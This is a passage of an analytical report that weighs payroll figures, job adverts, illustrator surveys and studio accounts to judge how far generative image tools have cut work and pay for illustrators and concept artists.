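- **Strikes.** They stopped film work in 2023 but ended that November, so they can't directly explain losses that were still growing in 2026.
- **Interest rates.** American rates rose steeply from March 2022, which made it more expensive to finance films and games. It is hard to separate this from the streaming cuts, since cheap borrowing had helped to pay for the boom.
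- **Games layoffs.** These probably add little to the 200,000, because official statistics usually count games companies as software publishers. They matter much more to concept artists than to Politano's total.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) estimates that California has lost 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022 and concludes that AI isn't responsible. About 57,000 of those losses match national and industry trends, and about 57,000 are specific to California. The report shows that the California-specific losses weren't worse in industries more exposed to AI. But if AI was destroying creative jobs everywhere, the effect would appear in the national losses, which this test leaves out.

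The report also finds that the quarter of California's creative occupations most exposed to AI gained jobs. That is better evidence, but the group includes software developers, whose employment is a poor guide to that of painters. Otis makes a strong case that high costs and the end of the streaming boom caused most of California's job losses. Its flat statement that AI played no part is harder to defend.

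Some of the lost jobs may also have turned into freelance work. Frishberg (2026), in *NYC’s creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says*, reports a think tank's finding that the number of self-employed creative workers in New York City had risen 12% since 2019, while employment in the city's creative industries fell about 6%. When a studio lays off an artist and hires her back by the day, a payroll job disappears, though she may still be doing the same work, probably without health insurance.

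### Job adverts

Job adverts can show a change in demand sooner than payroll counts. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) found that American adverts for creative professionals rose 8%, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. Adobe reads this as evidence that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing workers, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells generative image tools.

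The comparison is shaky because Adobe changed its source between the two dates. The first set of adverts came from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so the second set came from the data company Revelio Labs. A difference of 800 adverts could easily come from the switch, or from comparing September with April. Adobe acknowledges that it changed sources and that an advert isn't a hire.

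The share of adverts asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15% over the same months, which works out to about 650 of the 800 additional adverts. The number that didn't ask for AI skills barely changed. This looks more like employers wanting their designers and video editors to use the tools than like untrained people taking over the jobs. But adverts don't show how many clients now make their own pictures, and the job titles Adobe lists don't include illustrators.

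Adobe's two June 2026 reports seem to conflict. In one, the number of graphic designers on payrolls fell by 16,430, while in the other, adverts for creative staff rose. The reports cover different months, so hiring may have recovered after May 2025. The payroll count deserves more weight because it uses the same official survey in both years.

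## Surveys and interviews with illustrators

US statistics group illustrators with sculptors, and freelance sites record jobs but little of what passed between client and artist. Illustrators, however, can report that a client dropped a commission, cut the fee, or sent a generated picture and asked for something just like it. The share who report such experiences depends heavily on who is surveyed and how the question is worded. In recent surveys of illustrators, photographers and other creative workers, the share who say they have lost work or income to AI ranges from 12% to 58%.

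### The Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey

The best-known figures come from the Association of Illustrators (AOI), which has represented British illustrators since 1973. 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper known in English as The Beijing News, gives the main results. Of 549 illustrators, 46% had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI. More than half had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, with 22% reporting a fall of more than half. Another 31% had come under pressure to lower their fees, and clients had asked 27% to deliver faster. (These groups overlap.)

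Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in a year, 40% at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median estimate was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, a large sum when the median self-employed visual artist earned £12,500 in 2023. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives a much higher average loss of £9,262, which accompanies an earlier result that 32% of illustrators had lost work. A few very large losses can raise an average that far, so the two figures needn't conflict.

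The Association of Illustrators recruited respondents with an online invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*. Before the first question, the invitation lists effects that some illustrators were already seeing, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI-generated images in the commissioning process. The association then explains that it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. Several of the listed effects reappear in the results. The list may have reminded people of things that really happened, which would do little harm. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because an illustrator who has just lost a client to Midjourney has a much stronger reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than one who has had an ordinary year. The association did, however, also ask for answers from people whom AI had not affected.

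The rise from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026 needs care too, because the two surveys may have drawn different kinds of people. The 2025 figure seems sound, and The Independent also reports that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, though both outlets probably rely on the same survey. The 2026 report uses a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, about nine times as many as answered in 2026. If the 32% comes from the Association of Illustrators' *AI and Copyright Consultation Survey for Illustrators*, many of the people who answered it were reacting to the government's plans for copyright law, which could anger an illustrator who had never lost a job.

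With the true share unchanged at 32%, the 2026 survey would still have found 46% if illustrators who had lost work were 1.8 times as likely to answer as the rest. That is quite possible, but some of the rise is probably real, because the question appears to cover any loss so far, and that share can only go up among the same people. An earlier survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, reported by WritersServices, found that a quarter of the illustrators among them had lost work to AI.

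The association also found that 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work, against 36% of the others. Since the overall figure was 46%, the marginalised group must have made up about two fifths of the sample. The gap between the two groups could reflect discrimination, more precarious kinds of work, or who decided to reply.

### Paid to redraw a generated picture

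In the AOI survey, 62% of the illustrators had received AI-generated images in a brief or a mood board, the collage of pictures a client uses to show the feel they want. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, writes for a Brazilian comics site that 36% had been hired to copy AI-generated art. The Beijing News words this more loosely, saying that clients had asked them to copy, change or redraw it, which would include an illustrator who refused or who only borrowed a pose. Comics artists reported both losing jobs to AI and being paid to redraw or refine its output.

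Clients used to describe a picture in words and attach a few photographs. Many can now attach an image that looks finished. Generators have made it easier for clients to come up with a visual idea, but not to produce a picture they will publish. In these jobs, the client brings the idea and pays an illustrator to finish it, although a tool that produces finished-looking images might be expected to leave illustrators with the ideas.

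A generated picture in the brief could lower an illustrator's pay even when they get the job. Christopher Burdett estimates that a fantasy illustration takes 21.5 hours. The generated picture might save the illustrator the thumbnails and the detailed drawing, about four hours. If the client thinks the work is half done and offers half the fee, the illustrator's hourly pay drops by nearly 40%. The halved fee is hypothetical, but the pressure on pay is real. The saving could also be smaller than four hours, since a generated image may contain a building or a hand that has to change before anyone can draw it properly.

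### Artists who refuse the tools

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) vetted their respondents more carefully for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They surveyed 378 people between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 343 through social media and required them to prove that they were professionals, for instance by sending a portfolio. The other 35 came from a convention for professional artists or through artists the researchers trusted. Three quarters of the respondents earned their living mainly from art. The group included illustrators, concept artists, graphic designers and tattoo artists, and most lived in the United States.

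Among respondents, 85% never used generative AI in their work, and 88% never used it to make images. 99% disliked it, 92% of them strongly. But 45% came across generated images in their practice every day.

Other samples differ greatly from this one. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports a survey in which over half of creative workers were using AI, with more of the users among those who could "afford to take the risk". Jiang and colleagues explain why their own sample might lean one way. They presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong, negative views and put off those with neutral or positive ones. The lead researcher, who is also a professional illustrator, found most participants by asking artists in the same social network to pass the invitation on. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to describe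 all professional artists, and the 85% is best taken as a figure for artists who talk to one another online about AI.

Even within this survey, the wording of a question made a big difference. While 90% of the artists thought generative AI had reduced their opportunities for income, 54% said it had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral on that. Artists can look up their income, but judging lost opportunities partly means guessing what commissions they might have received.

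The answers about deadlines are more convincing because they run against the respondents' general mood. Of the sample, 65% had seen no change in turnaround times and 33% had seen shorter ones. If these artists were inclined to blame AI for everything, more of them would probably have reported shorter deadlines. The 33% is also fairly close to the AOI's 27%, which came from different people in a different country. Artists who refuse to use a generator have to meet a shorter deadline by working longer hours or spending less time on the picture.

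About a third of the artists had clients or bosses who encouraged AI, a third had ones who discouraged it, and a third reported neither. Those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers, and said the clients were concerned about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while advertising clients were more relaxed. A scientific illustrator and concept artist warned that art directors would blacklist anyone caught using AI. Encouragement came mostly from employers, who hoped to save time. One marketing worker's former boss told staff that people "who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Pressure to use AI to work faster therefore seems strongest in salaried jobs, where the employer benefits from the time saved.

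### Why the Japanese figure is so much lower

The Freelance League of Japan ran the largest survey online in October 2025 and received 24,991 responses, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. About 12% of respondents had lost income over the past year because of generative AI, a quarter of the share of British illustrators who had lost work.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports a much smaller survey of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators, which the Nikkei newspaper and Japan's Freelance Association ran in March and April 2026. In it, 22% said AI had reduced their income, 9% said their income had gone up, and 49% reported no change.

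| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 British illustrators | Lost work because a client used generative AI | 46% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly American | Generative AI had reduced their income | 54% |
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 creative freelancers | Lost at least 10% of their income in a year because of generative AI | 12% |
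| Nikkei and Freelance Association | About 300 Japanese visual creators | Income fell in a year because of generative AI | 22% |

Differences between the surveys' questions probably explain much of the gap. The 12% in the Japanese survey consists of 9.3% who lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% who lost more than half, so it excludes smaller losses. An illustrator who lost one book cover to a generator and replaced it with other work would count in the British survey but not in the Japanese one.

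The Japanese threshold, a tenth of income, is roughly £1,250 for a British visual artist on the median income. More than half of the illustrators who could estimate their loss put it at £2,500 or more. If everyone in the 46% could estimate their loss, at least 23% of the whole sample would pass the threshold. If only half of them could, and the rest had lost almost nothing, the figure would be nearer 12%. The two countries might not differ much.

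Occupation explains less. According to Amber V, in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*, illustrators made up 54.2% of the Japanese sample, manga artists 15% and animators 2.2%, while the rest did other creative work. Manga artists were probably safer in the early years, since the first generators were poorly suited to comics. But even if everyone who lost income had been an illustrator, which is surely not the case, only 22% of the illustrators would have been affected.

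Recruitment is harder to judge. A sample of 25,000 isn't automatically better than one of 549 if people choose whether to answer. The larger sample may well reach further beyond the people who were hurt, though, and it probably includes more part-timers with little income to lose. Of the Japanese respondents, 88.6% considered AI a threat to their livelihood, and 62.9% neither used it nor planned to. Most of these worried people still reported no large loss of income, which is a good reason to believe the ones who did.

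Surveys of creative workers have found more fear of harm from AI than harm so far, so a headline that combines the two will make the damage look several times larger. The Japan Times (2023) reported on a May 2023 survey of nearly 27,000 creators in which 58.5% worried about losing their jobs, but only some had already had contracts terminated. *Key Findings*, from the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration, reports that British creative workers were also more pessimistic about what AI would do to them than about what it had already done.

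The Nikkei survey is also one of the few to cover why illustrators' incomes fell. Among those whose income had fallen, 40% said that clients had cut orders by replacing the work with AI, and 24% blamed competitors who used it. The first reason fits the idea that AI lowers the bar for making pictures, and the second fits the idea that it speeds up illustrators' work. However, the 22% whose income fell were only about 66 people, so these answers come from roughly 26 and 16 of them. Some clients may also have had trained designers on their own staff make the pictures, which would be weaker evidence of a lower bar.

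### Logos in Bangladesh

Freelancers who compete mainly on price have a different attitude to the tools. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI. Hasan had freelanced for three years and found participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and 25 of the 30 were students. They are very different from the American artists in the other survey. A student selling designs on Upwork or Fiverr has no regular art director who might object to the tools, and competitors can quickly get the same software.

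One graphic designer told Hasan that a logo used to take three to five days, and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. He said many people were losing their jobs as a result. Counting eight-hour days, AI would take about a hundredth of the time. But prices suggest that the three to five days were more likely the time until delivery than the time spent drawing. Another participant remembered an unwritten rule among the freelancers he knew that nobody would design a logo for under five dollars. At that price, three full days of work would pay about 20 cents an hour.

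The five-dollar rule no longer holds, and the same man now sees logos going for one, two or three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid everyone, then AI and template sites such as Canva. If a three-dollar logo really takes 15 minutes, it pays $12 an hour, much better than the old rate as long as orders keep coming. But finding the client and making changes can easily take longer than designing the logo, and clients looking for a one-dollar logo can presumably make one themselves for free.

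Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". They take up AI to stay ahead, but competitors and clients have it too, so the price falls along with the hours. One woman said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered that they could do the job with AI. That belief can lower offers even if it is wrong, an effect that a test of what generators can do would miss. Another designer had to redo, in her own way, ideas that clients had generated themselves, much as the British illustrators did.

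We can learn more from the interviews about how this happens than about how often. Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said that using AI had lowered their own. Many thought AI would replace somebody else, such as beginners or people who didn't update their skills. A web developer said one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people, and that junior positions had gone. If he is right, faster work by senior designers is closing off entry-level jobs, at least in firms like his.

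### What illustrators charge now

Illustrators know what they charge, so their fees provide a check on these findings. Scott's *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common* reports a survey of 380 illustrators in which those who felt fairly paid, about one in five, charged £450 a day. At that rate, a 21.5-hour illustration should cost about £1,200.

Some buyers offer far less. An illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* had made cover art for around £450 fifteen years earlier and was now being offered £350 for some covers, before the agent's cut. That is less than a day's pay at the higher rate. The fee has roughly halved after inflation, although comparing a typical old fee with some of the new ones probably exaggerates the fall. Much of the decline must have come before image generators, as it did with the fees for *Magic* cards.

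Day rates are also a poor guide to annual income. At £450 a day, an artist would earn the median visual artist's £12,500 in about 28 days. *State of Illustration 2025*, an annual survey by the directory Hireillo, covered 1,500 illustrators worldwide. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that the survey found slower income growth and worse mental health, which is milder than the AOI's finding that more than half had earned less. Making a living is harder in comics, where 13% of British creators in a 2025 survey relied on state benefits, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*.

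A few illustrators have done well because clients wanted work visibly made by hand. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* draws on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, some of whom had thrived that year for this reason. An illustrator and printmaker in the Carnegie Mellon survey of 378 artists had also gained customers this way. In the Nikkei survey, 24% had met clients who wanted proof that they had not used AI. For those clients, a generated picture can't replace an artist's work, however good it is. This market might support a good number of illustrators, but agents have an incentive to promote it, and it doesn't help illustrators whose clients only need functional images such as icons.

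### From lost jobs to a total

Hundreds of illustrators in several countries have told organisations that they lost work to a client's use of AI. The organisations asked in different ways, and the loss of work clearly happens. Reports of clients sending generated pictures are at least as credible, because the illustrators have seen the pictures themselves and do not have to guess at the client's motives.

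The total number who have lost work is harder to establish, as a survey of British photographers shows. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' estimated 3,000 members responded, and that 58% of them, or about 350 people, had lost work. If none of the members who didn't respond had lost work, the true share would be 12%. If all of them had, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is believable, but the responses don't show where between them the true share lies. The AOI's survey was open to any illustrator who came across it, so it doesn't even have a response rate.

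Totals in pounds are less reliable. The photographers' association estimated that its members lost about £43.2 million in early 2025, an average of £14,400 each. That is exactly 3,000 times £14,400, so the association appears to have assumed that members who didn't reply lost as much as those who did. If a fifth had replied, as in the later survey, and the rest had lost nothing, the total would have been £8.6 million.

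Losing jobs doesn't always mean earning less, either. Photographers in the later survey reported earning 10% more than the year before, even though most of them had lost work to AI. They may have replaced it with better-paid jobs, or the worst-off may have left the profession and so not answered the survey. Some illustrators are leaving. Creative Boom interviewed one who took a full-time design job because so little was coming in, and another who became an art teacher.

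The AOI's own report warns against blaming everything on AI, since illustrators have also faced a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets. The watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie described clients whose budgets had been cut, agencies that had lost contracts and publications that had closed. Illustrators often can't tell whether they have lost work to AI or for one of these other reasons. One who used to get a steady stream of enquiries about album covers and beer labels called the past year "a ghost town". He would be unlikely to hear from a brewery that had started generating its own labels, or from one that had gone out of business.

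## Reports from studios and clients

Companies know better than illustrators why a commission disappeared, but few explain it publicly, and those that do are often responding to criticism. Most accounts from inside studios come from staff, anonymous suppliers and the occasional candid chief executive. These accounts are anecdotal, but unlike job counts, some of them show who made a picture after image generators became available.

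### What people in games expected

Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues (2023), in *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation*, interviewed 14 people from 12 Finnish games studios in November and December 2022, a few months after image generators reached the public. The group included art directors, artists and designers, with a median of 12 years in the industry. All of them had tried a generator, but only about a third used one daily, and most were still exploring what it could do for their work.

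They agreed that generators make more pictures in less time, and they expected illustrators' jobs to change most. One art director thought that a studio which used to hire five concept artists might now need two or three. Others who made hiring decisions also thought they could manage with fewer artists, though one chief executive said she would always pay a human rather than use a machine.

Two team leads estimated the generator's share of a finished piece at 80–90%. If that meant 80–90% fewer hours, artists would work five to ten times as fast. The experiment with Chinese illustrators found a much smaller time saving, so the leads probably meant the share of the image that the generator produced.

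Some interviewees had started making images for pitches themselves because their artists were too few or too busy, or because asking them took too long. Image generators made this a little easier for designers who couldn't paint.

By the following spring, Chinese illustrators were describing much larger changes. Rest of World interviewed several of them for an April 2023 report. In the same month, Liu and Liu (2023) spoke to people at outsourcing firms and games companies for *Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over*. An article on the MIT Media Lab's site describes an illustrator, under the pseudonym Zhang, who lost an order for 65 sketches after delivering his first draft.

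| Work | Before generators | With generators |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional game poster, freelance (Rest of World) | 3,000–7,000 yuan | A tenth of that, for correcting a generated poster |
| Game character from an outsourcing firm (Liu and Liu) | At least 8,000 yuan | About 2,000 yuan |
| Sketch by a freelancer (MIT Media Lab) | 120 yuan, or $17.70 | 2 cents to generate |
| One artist's daily output at a large games company (Rest of World) | One scene or character | 40 images for the bosses to choose from |

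Wang Si, a director at an outsourcing firm, told Liu and Liu that AI did the first half of the work and the artists polished the rest. If the artists' hours halved while the price of a character fell by three quarters, their income per hour also halved. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people. But if generators had only made artists faster, competition should have cut prices by no more than the proportion of hours saved. A bigger fall suggests that suppliers were desperate for orders or that clients no longer thought the skill was worth much.

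Suppliers had good reason to be desperate. China stopped licensing new games for months from 2021, and its games market shrank by about 10% in 2022. Wang's firm laid off about 30% of its staff in early 2023, and a studio in Chongqing laid off five of its 15 character illustrators. One illustrator at the Chongqing studio thought AI was partly to blame, but some art designers told Liu and Liu that the licence freeze was the real reason. A recruiter estimated that illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year, and blamed regulation and the slowing economy as well as AI.

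The remaining illustrators at the Chongqing studio still drew the characters and used generators for clothes and accessories, which is acceleration with a smaller staff. The independent developer Xiao Di is a clearer case of lowering the bar, because he used to pay art studios for characters and backdrops and now generates them himself. Zhang's client may have done the same, or may have given the job to a trained employee.

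### What happened next in China

For *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry*, Guo and Wen (2025) interviewed nine people in the industry between 2023 and 2025. Some who at first said they didn't use generative AI had taken up several tools by early 2025. One interviewee's employer, an art outsourcing firm, was close to bankruptcy and had laid off more than half its employees as clients turned to generators. Two others said that large and small studios were now generating simple assets that they had previously outsourced.

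So the cuts that the Finnish art director expected for concept artists seem to have affected outside suppliers first. These suppliers produced variations on a settled style, which were already largely a commodity.

Within the games companies, Guo and Wen found that staff used AI for reference images and, with minor corrections, for backgrounds, but not for the pictures that players pay for, such as character designs and "skins" (alternative costumes). The models got some cultural details wrong, such as putting Japanese gates in Chinese gardens. Some people who tried to produce finished art by prompting alone found it slower than drawing, though two interviewees blamed poor prompting.

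Makers of cheap web games were less cautious and used generated art more directly. Lion Rock Tales' *The unseen creators* (2025) describes two brothers who make mini-games for Chinese phones. One does the art and the other the programming, and neither has formal training in his role. Generators have reduced the skill they need, but they may never have been able to afford an illustrator.

### Larian and its 23 concept artists

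In December 2025 Larian Studios, which made the hit role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*, announced its next game, *Divinity*. On 16 December Bloomberg published an interview with the studio's head, Swen Vincke. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*, he said the studio was using generative AI to explore ideas, improve presentations, write placeholder text and "develop concept art". He also said that nothing generated would appear in the finished game and that everyone at the company was "more or less OK" with the arrangement.

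Vincke also hoped to finish the game in three to four years instead of six, according to Gamepressure's *Larian Studios CEO explains generative AI use in development of Divinity*. But Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made* quotes Bloomberg as reporting that he had seen no big efficiency gains from AI. The interviewer then released part of the transcript, in which Vincke insisted that a technology company has to use the tools anyway, according to Nintendo Wire's summary (2025).

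Many players were angry, and some argued that using AI even for early concepts replaces human ideas. Vincke replied the same day that Larian wasn't replacing its concept artists. It had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He denied saying that generators developed the concept art. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Larian Draws Clear Line on AI for Divinity*, he wrote that the artists used generators for a rough outline of a composition, much as they used Google and art books, and then replaced the outline with original work.

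Carcasole (2025) reports in *Larian Studios CEO Says "A Lot Has Become Lost in Translation"* that former employees publicly criticised the effect of the tools on their work at Larian. Daniel Vávra, the founder of Warhorse Studios, defended the company, saying that "absolutely everyone else" was doing the same. Vincke then wrote that it would be irresponsible not to evaluate new technology, and promised to answer questions on Reddit.

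*Larian backs down on using AI art in Divinity* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Vincke announced that Larian would stop using generative AI while developing concept art. He wanted to leave no doubt about where the art came from. PC Gamer noted that the studio was still trying the tools in other departments. Vincke added that if Larian ever generated assets for a game, it would use a model trained on data the studio owned.

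The Larian case does not show that the tools lowered the skill needed for concept art or sped it up much. Trained artists made the concept art before, during and after the experiment, and Vincke saw less of a speed-up than he had hoped for. Larian's decision to stop using the tools is better evidence about customers than about the tools, though a studio that was saving months would probably have found them harder to give up. Larian could also afford to hire after a huge success, so it is a poor guide to what a struggling studio would do.

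### When the client sends a finished picture

Vincke described artists who looked at generated images when they found them useful. Concept artists complain much more about images they haven't asked for. Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* reports on interviews by the site This Week in Videogames with a dozen games concept artists. All said generators had made their work harder, even when a client supplied the images only as references. The art director Paul Scott Canavan said more and more clients now generate something close to what they want and ask him for "something like this".

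Concept artists normally begin with rough thumbnails, and clients expect most of a thumbnail to change. When a client arrives with a generated picture, it already has lighting, texture and mood, so the client gets attached to it before anyone has worked out how the place functions. The artist's sketch of a place that would work then looks worse than the generated picture. Creative Bloq calls this "first experience bias" and compares it to film editing, where directors grow fond of the placeholder music and ask the composer to imitate it.

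In *Should You Hire an AI Artist or a Concept Artist?*, Miguel Nogueira, a concept artist who sells his services as an alternative to AI, gives two examples from his own clients. The first is a generated plaza for an upper-class utopia, which was well lit and readable but had bridges that led nowhere and features that would be dangerous in a real building. Another client had generated a detective for a science-fiction dystopia who looked more like a superhero. Nogueira removed the shoulder ornaments and extra pouches, trimmed the moustache and gave the jacket a more sober colour, because none of those details had a purpose in the story.

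In the earlier quarry example, a generated picture might save the 2.5 hours spent making thumbnails and choosing one. But if the design underneath turns out not to work, the artist has to repeat the 7.5 hours of painting. By this rough estimate, the picture saves time on average only if the design fails in fewer than one job in three. The true threshold depends on how much of the painting the artist can rescue, and a client who refuses to give up the first picture lowers it.

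Jack Kirby Crosby, one of the dozen, said generated images worm their way into his head and he has to work to get free of them. The same thing happened to the people who sketched chatbot characters with Midjourney. Others find a generated picture hard to research because it has no history to follow, whereas a photograph of a real plaza leads to an architect, a period and more photographs.

In 2022, one of the Finnish team leads expected artists to be "super happy" to receive Midjourney images that they could paint over. A narrative designer in the same study feared becoming "the assistant to the AI". The dozen concept artists are closer to the designer's view, though people who commission art still like the arrangement. Guo and Wen's interviewees said that these clients use generated images to give clearer directions. Both accounts can be true, because a generated image can save the client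 an hour of explaining, while the artist may spend more than that undoing it.

About a third of Nogueira's clients had tried AI before coming to him, but the tools had not made it easy enough for them to produce the art they needed themselves. People who were happy with their generated art had no reason to call him.

### Where the work did get faster

There are few good figures for how much the tools speed up exploration. The most striking comes from the artist at a large games company in Guangdong, who reported making 40 images a day. If an art director spent five minutes on each, reviewing one artist's daily output would take more than three hours. The artist also said that colleagues were staying late to produce more because they feared layoffs, so part of the increase came from longer hours.

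More recent evidence is modest. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) reports 20 interviews at American and European games studios that had adopted at least some AI. The productivity gains the Wharton researchers found were anecdotal and came from writing and project management. Some companies made employees justify requests for access to the tools.

Senior people in games mostly describe AI as a help with routine work. Thomas Mahler, the head of Moon Studios, accepts it for repetitive tasks but not for art or storytelling (Palumbo, 2026, *Moon Studios' Thomas Mahler Draws a Clear Line on AI*). In Gerblick's *I look at AI almost like a toddler* (2026), an artist who worked on the early *Halo* games argues more bluntly that AI speeds up work for people who already have the skills: "Unless you know what you're doing, AI is not going to help you." That is too strong as a general rule, given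 the brothers' mini-games, but it may well hold for a large studio.

Huanxiong Studio in Chengdu is a more convincing example because its head had no obvious reason to play the tools down. He started using Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in 2023, and told Rest of World that they could polish illustrations but couldn't come up with designs for a client's specific needs. The generators of the time sped up finishing work at his company but had not replaced anyone there.

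### Who cut, who hired and what reasons they gave

Clear cases from 2025 and 2026 of a well-known studio cutting concept artists because of generators are hard to find. Larian was adding to its team. Warhorse replaced a translator with AI, TechSpot reports. Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, laid off its head of AI and several of his team, according to TweakTown's *Take-Two lays off its head of AI and several team members*. None of these cases shows that generators lowered standards for art or sped up its production.

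An earlier case, at the games company MindArk, is less clear. The company laid off artists and said that the remaining employees had made development more efficient. The Decoder could not establish how many people had lost their jobs or which AI tools, if any, had taken over their work. If the company's account is right, a smaller staff was developing games faster.

Games artists have lost jobs. Combrinck (2026), in *Inside the game industry lay-offs*, attributes the layoffs to overhiring during the pandemic, a global slowdown and companies' preference for investing in AI, among other causes. A studio that cuts artists to pay for AI investment may not have found a way to do their work with AI. One of Guo and Wen's interviewees said that companies in China use the tools secretly and would never name AI as the reason for a layoff, which helps explain why clear cases of AI replacing artists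 are rare there.

The change can also happen without a layoff. *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026) describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian illustrator who joined a textbook publisher after finishing a graphic design degree in 2025. The publisher hired her to draw, but she ended up writing instructions for an image generator, a role she calls "prompt editor". Her account went viral on Instagram, which suggests that other people recognised the experience.

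This is nominally acceleration, because a trained artist still makes the pictures. But if the job no longer involves drawing, the publisher has less reason to replace the artist with someone who can draw when she leaves. A beginner in that job also gets little practice at drawing, the skill she trained for.

Azmi also cites government figures showing that Malaysia had 1,087 job losses between 2022 and 2025 for every 1,000 workers in a group that covers creative work, advertising, marketing and public relations. The number can exceed 1,000 because some people lost more than one job. This was by far the highest rate among the occupations studied, but the group includes much more than illustration, and the figures don't separate AI from other causes.

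### Why some clients refuse generated images

Ownership worried games professionals from the start. More than half of the people Vimpari and colleagues interviewed kept generated images out of the final product for legal or ethical reasons. The law has since become clearer in China, where the Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that copyright can protect a generated picture if it reflects a person's choices, such as the wording of the prompt and later adjustments. The ruling helps Chinese clients who want to own a picture, but it doesn't settle concerns about whose art the model was trained on. Larian insisted on using its own data because of those concerns.

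Other refusals protect a company's reputation. Paizo, an American publisher of role-playing games, told contributors in 2023 that it wanted work by human artists only. In January 2026 a games publisher refused to work with developers who use any AI. Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) criticised the policy for banning good uses along with bad ones. Such refusals keep work for trained people regardless of what the tools can do, so they are not evidence of a lower bar or of acceleration.

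Customers have also objected to AI art. Kotaku reported in 2023 that Chinese players had criticised NetEase, Tencent and HoYoverse for using AI. One player told Rest of World that he didn't mind AI-made costumes but wouldn't pay as much for them. In June 2026 the developer of *1666 Amsterdam* apologised for generated images in a demo and promised none in the full game, according to Gerblick's *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* (2026). The team had got so used to the images that, as the lead developer put it in GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*, "we didn't even realize it was AI anymore".

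This pressure protects some artists better than others. Players look most closely at the characters and costumes they buy, and Guo and Wen found that studios were much more willing to use AI for backgrounds. Concept art is even less protected, because the audience usually doesn't see it. Larian's customers could object to its use of AI in concept art only because Vincke had told an interviewer about it.

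Some clients go further and seek out work that looks handmade. The illustration agents who spoke to AI Central said this work gained value in 2025, and a few examples support this. The Central Illustration Agency in London signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker, IllustrationX took on a linocut artist, and Spotify used hand-drawn illustration in its 2025 year-end campaign. But none of this shows that clients paid more. Marie-Christine Brisson, who co-founded one agency, said that a return to handcrafted styles "will come", so she seems to be predicting the change rather than reporting it.

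If the premium exists, it comes from buyers who want a particular person's work, which was never a commodity. The same article expects competent illustrators without a distinctive style to suffer most. Some companies had little use for a distinctive style even before generators, and clients who already wanted copies lose little by generating them. An employee at a major online shopping platform told The Verge that managers at large companies had often instructed graphic designers to copy competitors' look, as quoted in Slashdot's *Graphics Artists In China Push Back On AI and Its Averaging Effect*.

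### Which cases reach the press

By the summer of 2025, nearly 8,000 games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, disclosed that they used generative AI, up from about 1,000 a year earlier. These figures come from a Totally Human analysis reported by Video Games Chronicle, and the disclosures cover text and sound as well as pictures. Only a handful of the games made headlines, and those tended to have a famous name attached or an odd-looking image that players spotted. Press coverage therefore probably makes cases of customers punishing studios look much more common than they are.

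Journalists also choose whom to ask. Wood (2026), in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, gathered the views of more than 30 developers, which helps explain their reasons but can't show how many developers share them. A Chinese studio may hide the part AI played in layoffs, while a company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate it.

Clients who stop commissioning artists attract the least attention. When Xiao Di began generating his own characters, no studio announced a layoff and no player complained. His case became known because a reporter happened to be writing about artists in China.
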